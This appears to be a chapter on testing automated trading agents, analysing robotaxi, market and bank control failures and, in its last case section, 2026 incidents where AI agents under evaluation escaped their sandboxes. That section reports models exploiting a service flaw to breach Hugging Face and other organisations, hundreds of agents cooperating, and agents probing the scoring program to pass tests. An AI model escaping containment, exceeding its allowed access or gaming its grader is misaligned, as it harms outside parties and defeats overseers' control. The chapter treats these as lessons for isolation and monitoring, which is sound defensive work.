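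Waymo reports that through June 2026 its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same miles, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58. With only three crashes, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the estimated human rate is exactly right.

The reported crash rate for human drivers is too low because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimate of 382 after correcting for underreporting. A fleet with 190 crashes per 100 million miles would therefore look as safe as human drivers under the first figure and about twice as safe under the second. Underreporting matters most for minor crashes, since people rarely fail to report a death. Waymo's record is also limited to the places where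 it operates, which analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note are only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

Deaths remain hard to study even with 271 million miles of driving. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents over that distance, so even a record with no fatal accidents would barely show an improvement. The latest software version also drove only some of those miles, and many earlier versions drove the rest.

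*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which avoids the problem of counting miles. It covers every company that files US crash reports for driverless operation, and its results agree with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo found. But this method can't show that driverless cars crash less, because a crash type's share of the total can fall when other types become more common.

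None of these studies directly tests Waymo's simulator. A direct test would record the simulator's predictions for a software version before launch and compare them with that version's crashes on the road. A low crash rate could also be due to careful road testing, cautious expansion or good remote support.

### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

An automated vehicle that cannot continue safely needs a fallback that brings it to a "minimal risk condition", which means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach this condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the incident from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

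| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts pulling over and drags her about 20 feet |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
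| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane. After the collision, it had to either stay where it was or pull out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that this choice depended partly on where the impact occurred, and that the software wrongly classified this one as a side impact. The car never recognized that somebody was underneath. It stopped pulling over early only because a wheel slipped, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

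Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote the technical report, identified no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over as its programmers intended, given the information it received. A tester who supplied the correct impact location would have seen this fallback work. Testing in a simulator that gives the planner exact positions, as *TeraSim* did with Autoware, would not reveal the problem either. A tester has to put a pedestrian under the simulated car and give the software wrong or incomplete information about the collision to find it.

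After three weeks of simulations and reviews of old driving data, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Random driving would take 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of producing one. Testers can construct the situation, but only if they think of it. Cruise staff had called tracking the pedestrian in such a crash "unrealistic".

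Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. It reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. This check is necessary, but it covers only the crash that prompted the repair, and the software could make the same classification error in a different collision.

Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff before moving a car after a collision. He also suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the decision to pull over automatically. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and a trading halt leaves the account exposed to further losses, so neither is safe in every situation.

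### Hundreds of cars ask for help

Waymo's cars waited for remote staff when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure when its fleet was smaller, and that it had worked in smaller outages.

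At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they needed outside help, according to the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights, and Waymo notes that ordinary congestion may have caused some.

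A simple model shows how a procedure that works for one car can fail for a fleet. If requests arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ and staff can answer them at an average rate $\mu$, the average time from request to completed answer is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

as long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute. With eight requests a minute, cars wait an average of 30 seconds. With 9.5, they wait two minutes. With 16, the backlog grows by six a minute, so after 55 minutes there are 330 requests waiting and a new one takes over half an hour. (These numbers are made up, and a real backlog would grow more slowly because stopped cars don't send new requests.) A test with one car would show a prompt answer every time.

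Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but this didn't immediately clear the streets, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

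The city's count probably misses many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also conflicts somewhat with Waymo's claim that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters found a Waymo car blocking traffic at the burning substation and had to move it, though it may have stopped for a reason other than the dark signals.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A simulation of the cars alone would have missed it. Testers would have to include the support staff, the hotline and congestion. They might also have to include a partial loss of the phone network, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile service. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis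 blocked others, so testers would also need to simulate the cars together.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both should reduce the backlog in a similar outage. San Francisco also wants companies to test their emergency plans in exercises with public agencies, with requirements that increase with fleet size. Waymo's changes for dark signals don't address an earthquake, which could block roads, cut communications and require evacuations at the same time.

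### What carries over to trading

The Cruise crash is another reason to test automatic liquidation with lost or duplicated messages, when the recorded holding may be wrong. The tester should check that the liquidation waits until the recorded holding matches the broker's records, and find out how much the account could lose while it waits.

Something similar to the power cut could happen in trading. During a market fall, thousands of agents may call the same LLM provider or ask their owners for approval at the same time. Each agent can pass a test alone, but the answers may all come late when many agents ask together. A fleet test should trigger the limits on many accounts at once, under the actual restrictions on computing, support and broker connections.

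Calibration carries over less well from driving to trading because the physics of braking is stable. A stopping distance that engineers measured in June will still be accurate in September if the car, tires and road are similar. Slippage can change in that time because other traders have changed their methods, perhaps to exploit the agent being tested. Drivers also adapt, and some may cut in front of a robotaxi because they expect it to brake, but this doesn't change its stopping distance.

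Waymo can add up miles from hundreds of cars because, on an ordinary day, the cars mostly meet different road users in different places. An operator can't add up the trading days of eight hundred accounts in the same way if they all trade the same stock, because they are all exposed to the same price movements.

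## Failures after testing and during testing

Regulators who investigate a trading failure can demand the firm's logs and emails, so their reports show in detail how controls fail in operation. The most useful reports cover the Flash Crash of 2010, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. None of these failures involved an LLM, but in each case a program kept sending orders without a person approving every one. In 2026, AI agents also did damage while developers were still testing them, because the agents could reach real systems from the test environment.

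### A selling program that followed volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then quickly recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes how a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post reprinting the findings' summary and press coverage, identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. The firm used an algorithm from Barclays but chose the settings itself.

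The settings told the algorithm to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time the sale took. This sounds cautious, because high volume usually means that many people are buying. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells leads to $c$ contracts of trading in total, and unrelated trading adds $B$ contracts a minute. Volume then follows

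$$V_{k+1} = B + 0.09\,c\,V_k$$

If $c$ is 1, volume settles about 10% above $B$. If $c$ is 5, it settles 82% above $B$, and the algorithm sells correspondingly faster. Once $c$ exceeds about 11, volume and selling grow without limit. This is a toy model, but something similar happened that afternoon.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Buy orders in the E-Mini book have fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion |
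| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had recently bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%, and buy orders shrink to about $58 million |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
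| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes its sale |

The 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds added about 2,400 to the algorithm's sales target for the next minute, although the traders had absorbed only 200. The fund sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In a similar program earlier, it had used manual trading and algorithms that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

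A backtest or an order book replay would have missed the problem because recorded volume doesn't rise when the tested algorithm sells. An agent-based simulator could have shown it if the programmed traders resold what they bought. A test that takes much less work would also have shown it. The tester could feed the algorithm a tenfold increase in volume while keeping the order book thin, and check whether it tries to sell ten times as fast.

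### Automatic pauses that removed the buyers

Individual stocks had a separate crisis from about 2:45 p.m., just before the E-Mini began to recover. Many firms that normally keep buy and sell orders in the market had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move, and the systems paused as intended. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms returned with fewer or worse bids, and a significant number withdrew completely.

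Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders from ordinary investors, and some shares sold for a cent. Over 98% of shares still traded within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, so only a small part of the market broke down completely. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. If an operator's stop-loss had sold $97,000 of stock for half that amount, the trade would have stood, and the operator would have lost $51,500 of the original $100,000.

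In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic freeze worked well because it blocked the LLM agents while the value traders kept buying. In 2010, the firms that supplied the bids had their own freezes. Each firm could have tested its freeze alone and passed. To find the danger, a simulator would have to give many buyers the same kind of freeze and let stop-loss orders keep arriving.

The five-second exchange pause seems to have helped, since selling pressure eased and buyers returned right afterward, though one such recovery is weak evidence that the pause caused it. The exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' own pauses removed only their own orders.

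CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, also describes its own market more favorably than the regulators do. It compared the price ranges of the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index. At the height of the crash, the E-Mini's one-minute range fell to as little as 20% of the fund's, and CME Group concludes that the E-Mini's order book was much deeper and more resilient. This doesn't contradict the regulators' figures, because a book can be much thinner than it was in the morning and still be deeper than another one. CME Group also had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, a tester who built a simulator from CME Group's account would probably put the missing buyers in a different place than one who used the regulators' account.

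### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million after installing new software correctly on seven servers out of eight. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

The software was part of a router that split customers' parent orders into child orders. Knight updated it for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and determined when Power Peg should stop, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

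Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system started sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders even though the parent orders had been filled. Knight's staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy and short positions of $3.15 billion.

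Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where these trades collected, but no code connected the limit to the router. If the $6.65 billion of positions had accumulated evenly, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff noticed the growing positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one that stopped some strategies when they lost too much.

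Testing the new code more thoroughly would have done little good, because the code worked. The fault was that one of the eight live servers didn't have it. A separate test environment would probably have had the new code on every server, so it would not have reproduced the fault. The simplest check is to compare the files on all eight servers, which needs no simulation. If testers instead send small orders and let the system choose a server at random for each, there is a $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 7%, chance that 20 orders all miss the faulty server. Testers can remove that risk by sending one order to each server.

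Two simulated tests could still have revealed how bad a fault would be. Testers could have reported enough false fills to push the account above $2 million and checked whether orders stopped. They could also have rehearsed removing the new code and then sent an order, which would have shown that the old function came back. Knight's compliance review included neither test. It mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

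A simulator with fixed prices would have understated the loss even if it had reproduced the fault. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight also had an earlier warning about its testing. In October 2011, one of its desks was still using test data from a weekend disaster recovery exercise when the market opened on Monday, and its automatic quotes lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check for leftover test data and changed the system involved, but didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. Every test should end with somebody confirming that its data, settings and connections have been removed.

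### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The Citigroup case involved many more working controls. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares (a group of stocks traded together). The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit cost about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The timeline comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

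| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | The desk that monitors internal orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 8:54 | The trader starts entering the basket |
| 8:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader overrides every warning that allows it |
| Immediately after | Hard blocks stop $248 billion, and the trader confirms the remaining $196 billion |
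| 8:56:40 | The trading algorithm rejects $7 billion and starts selling the other $189 billion in small pieces |
| Over the next 14 minutes | Other controls suspend orders worth $163 billion |
| 9:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position and looks for the cause |
| 9:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the basket |
| 9:31 | A monitoring team sends an email about the incident |

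By the time of the cancellation, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. A broad European index had fallen by just over 4% from its previous close, and the firm lost $48 million. The loss would presumably have been far larger if the algorithm had tried to sell the whole $189 billion at once instead of spreading the sale over the day.

A missing price helped to hide the error. The system should have multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price, but the data feed was down and it used −1 instead. One field displayed −58,000,000, which apart from the sign was the number the trader expected. A warning about the basket's total value also omitted that value because the price was missing. Testers could have found both faults by disconnecting the price feed, as in the fault-injection test described earlier. Other fields and the final confirmation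 box did show the correct total, so better data might not have stopped somebody who wasn't reading the screen.

Citigroup lacked the most important control, a hard cap on the whole basket. It capped each stock in a basket at $2 billion, which alone would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion, though a cap on the number of shares also applied. Citigroup's New York desk had had a basket cap since 2013. Simulating a single oversized basket would have revealed the gap, even though the $2 billion cap would have passed a test with orders just above and below it.

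Another control suspended an order when the stock's price moved too far. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices more volatile and didn't review it again until after the incident. The control worked at 15%, but it suspended only $2.4 billion of orders.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and investment firms, criticizes Citigroup for testing each system separately without testing how an order moved through several in a row. An end-to-end test would have started with the mistyped number and continued until an order reached a simulated exchange or a block stopped it. It could also have followed the alerts to the monitoring team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. A test that only checked whether the trading system generated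 alerts would have passed.

An earlier incident at the same firm shows how staff can get around a block. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for exceeding its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part, for 2 million shares, without a price limit. They didn't discover the rejected sale until after the close. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. A simulation that ends when the exchange rejects an order would count the rejection as a success, so tests should also include the people who handle rejected orders.

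Citigroup has since added a basket cap of $4 billion and reduced the cap for each stock to $250 million. The basket cap would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it would still allow an order 60 times the intended $58 million. Whether it protects the desk therefore depends on how large the desk's normal baskets are.

### Agents that left the test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards. This makes sense for measuring the worst a model could do, but it leaves people outside the test with less protection, so isolating the test environment matters more than usual.

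OpenAI assumed the environment was isolated. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that was connected to the outside. According to Dubach's account on his website, a previously unknown flaw in that service gave the agents a route to the internet. They reached several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The first outside action that Hugging Face could recover was on 9 July. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about 17,600 recorded actions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. Hugging Face had therefore contained the agents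 before OpenAI publicly identified them. A kill switch is of little use if the operator doesn't know that the agents have left the test environment.

OpenAI's technical report lists earlier incidents, including unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Like Knight's 97 emails, these warnings didn't lead anyone to stop the system.

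Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and concluded in August 2026 that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. On either account, they were pursuing their assigned task and do not seem to have set out to cause harm, so a test for malicious intentions would probably have missed the risk. METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and testing one agent at a time could not have revealed that cooperation.

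Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models released software that ran on 15 systems. An agent may mistake a real company for a simulated one if it assumes that everything it can reach is part of the test, so its judgment is a poor substitute for isolating the test environment.

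Before putting an agent into the environment, testers can check for simple configuration errors by running a script there that tries to contact a server they own. Any message that arrives shows that the environment is open to the outside. They should repeat this check after every settings change. It wouldn't have found OpenAI's problem, because nobody knew about the flaw. To guard against unknown flaws, testers have to assume that each permitted service will eventually fail, work out what an agent could reach through it, and put an alarm outside the environment, where the agent can't interfere with it.

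OpenAI worked with the service's maker on the flaw. Repairing it closes the route the agents used, but there may be others. Operators of trading agents have an easier job, since a simulated account doesn't need a password that works on a real exchange. If the password isn't on the machine or anywhere the agent can reach, a wrong setting can't turn a simulated trade into a real one.

### What a collection of failures can show

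In most of these cases, the component that a tester would have examined most closely worked as intended. Knight's new code handled orders correctly, and Citigroup's algorithm followed its schedule. The damage came from a missed server, an old threshold, an unexpected connection or an alert that nobody acted on.

Some cases don't fit this pattern. Power Peg was defective, and a simple retest in 2005 could have exposed the defect. In the Flash Crash, the selling rule itself was unsuitable for a thin market. The pattern is also partly due to how the cases were selected, because faults that testers find before launch don't lead to official investigations.

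Suppose a firm has 90 programming errors and 10 installation errors, and its tests catch 95% of the programming errors but only 20% of the installation errors. On average, 4.5 programming errors and 8 installation errors remain. If each is equally likely to cause an accident, installation errors will be behind 64% of accidents, although they were only 10% of the original faults. A firm that responded by giving up its program tests would then have 90 programming errors in operation instead of 4.5. (The numbers are made up.)

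Accident reports also don't give failure rates. The FCA describes one mistyped basket that got through, but an operator would also need to know how many the controls stopped. Regulators investigate whether a firm broke the rules, so they look for missing controls and are likely to find some. A firm with the same gaps but no accident might never appear in their reports. Companies can also revise their own descriptions of an incident. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later updated its description to include limited use of four accounts on outside services.

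Citigroup's accident combined a typing error, a missing price, a missing cap, overridden warnings and a monitoring desk that didn't react. A tester could have checked for this kind of failure without guessing the combination, which would be one of 15,504 possible sets of five from a list of 20 faults. The tester could have assumed that everything before the last block had failed, sent a $444 billion basket straight to it and seen whether anything got through. The same approach would have worked for Knight's unconnected position limit, although the right test looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time.

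Operators can collect some of the missing figures by recording every order a control rejects, every warning someone overrides and every alert nobody answers. If a trading desk overrides 500 warnings a month and all but one of the orders that triggered them are legitimate, its traders have probably stopped reading the warnings. With these records, the operator can discover this before an accident.
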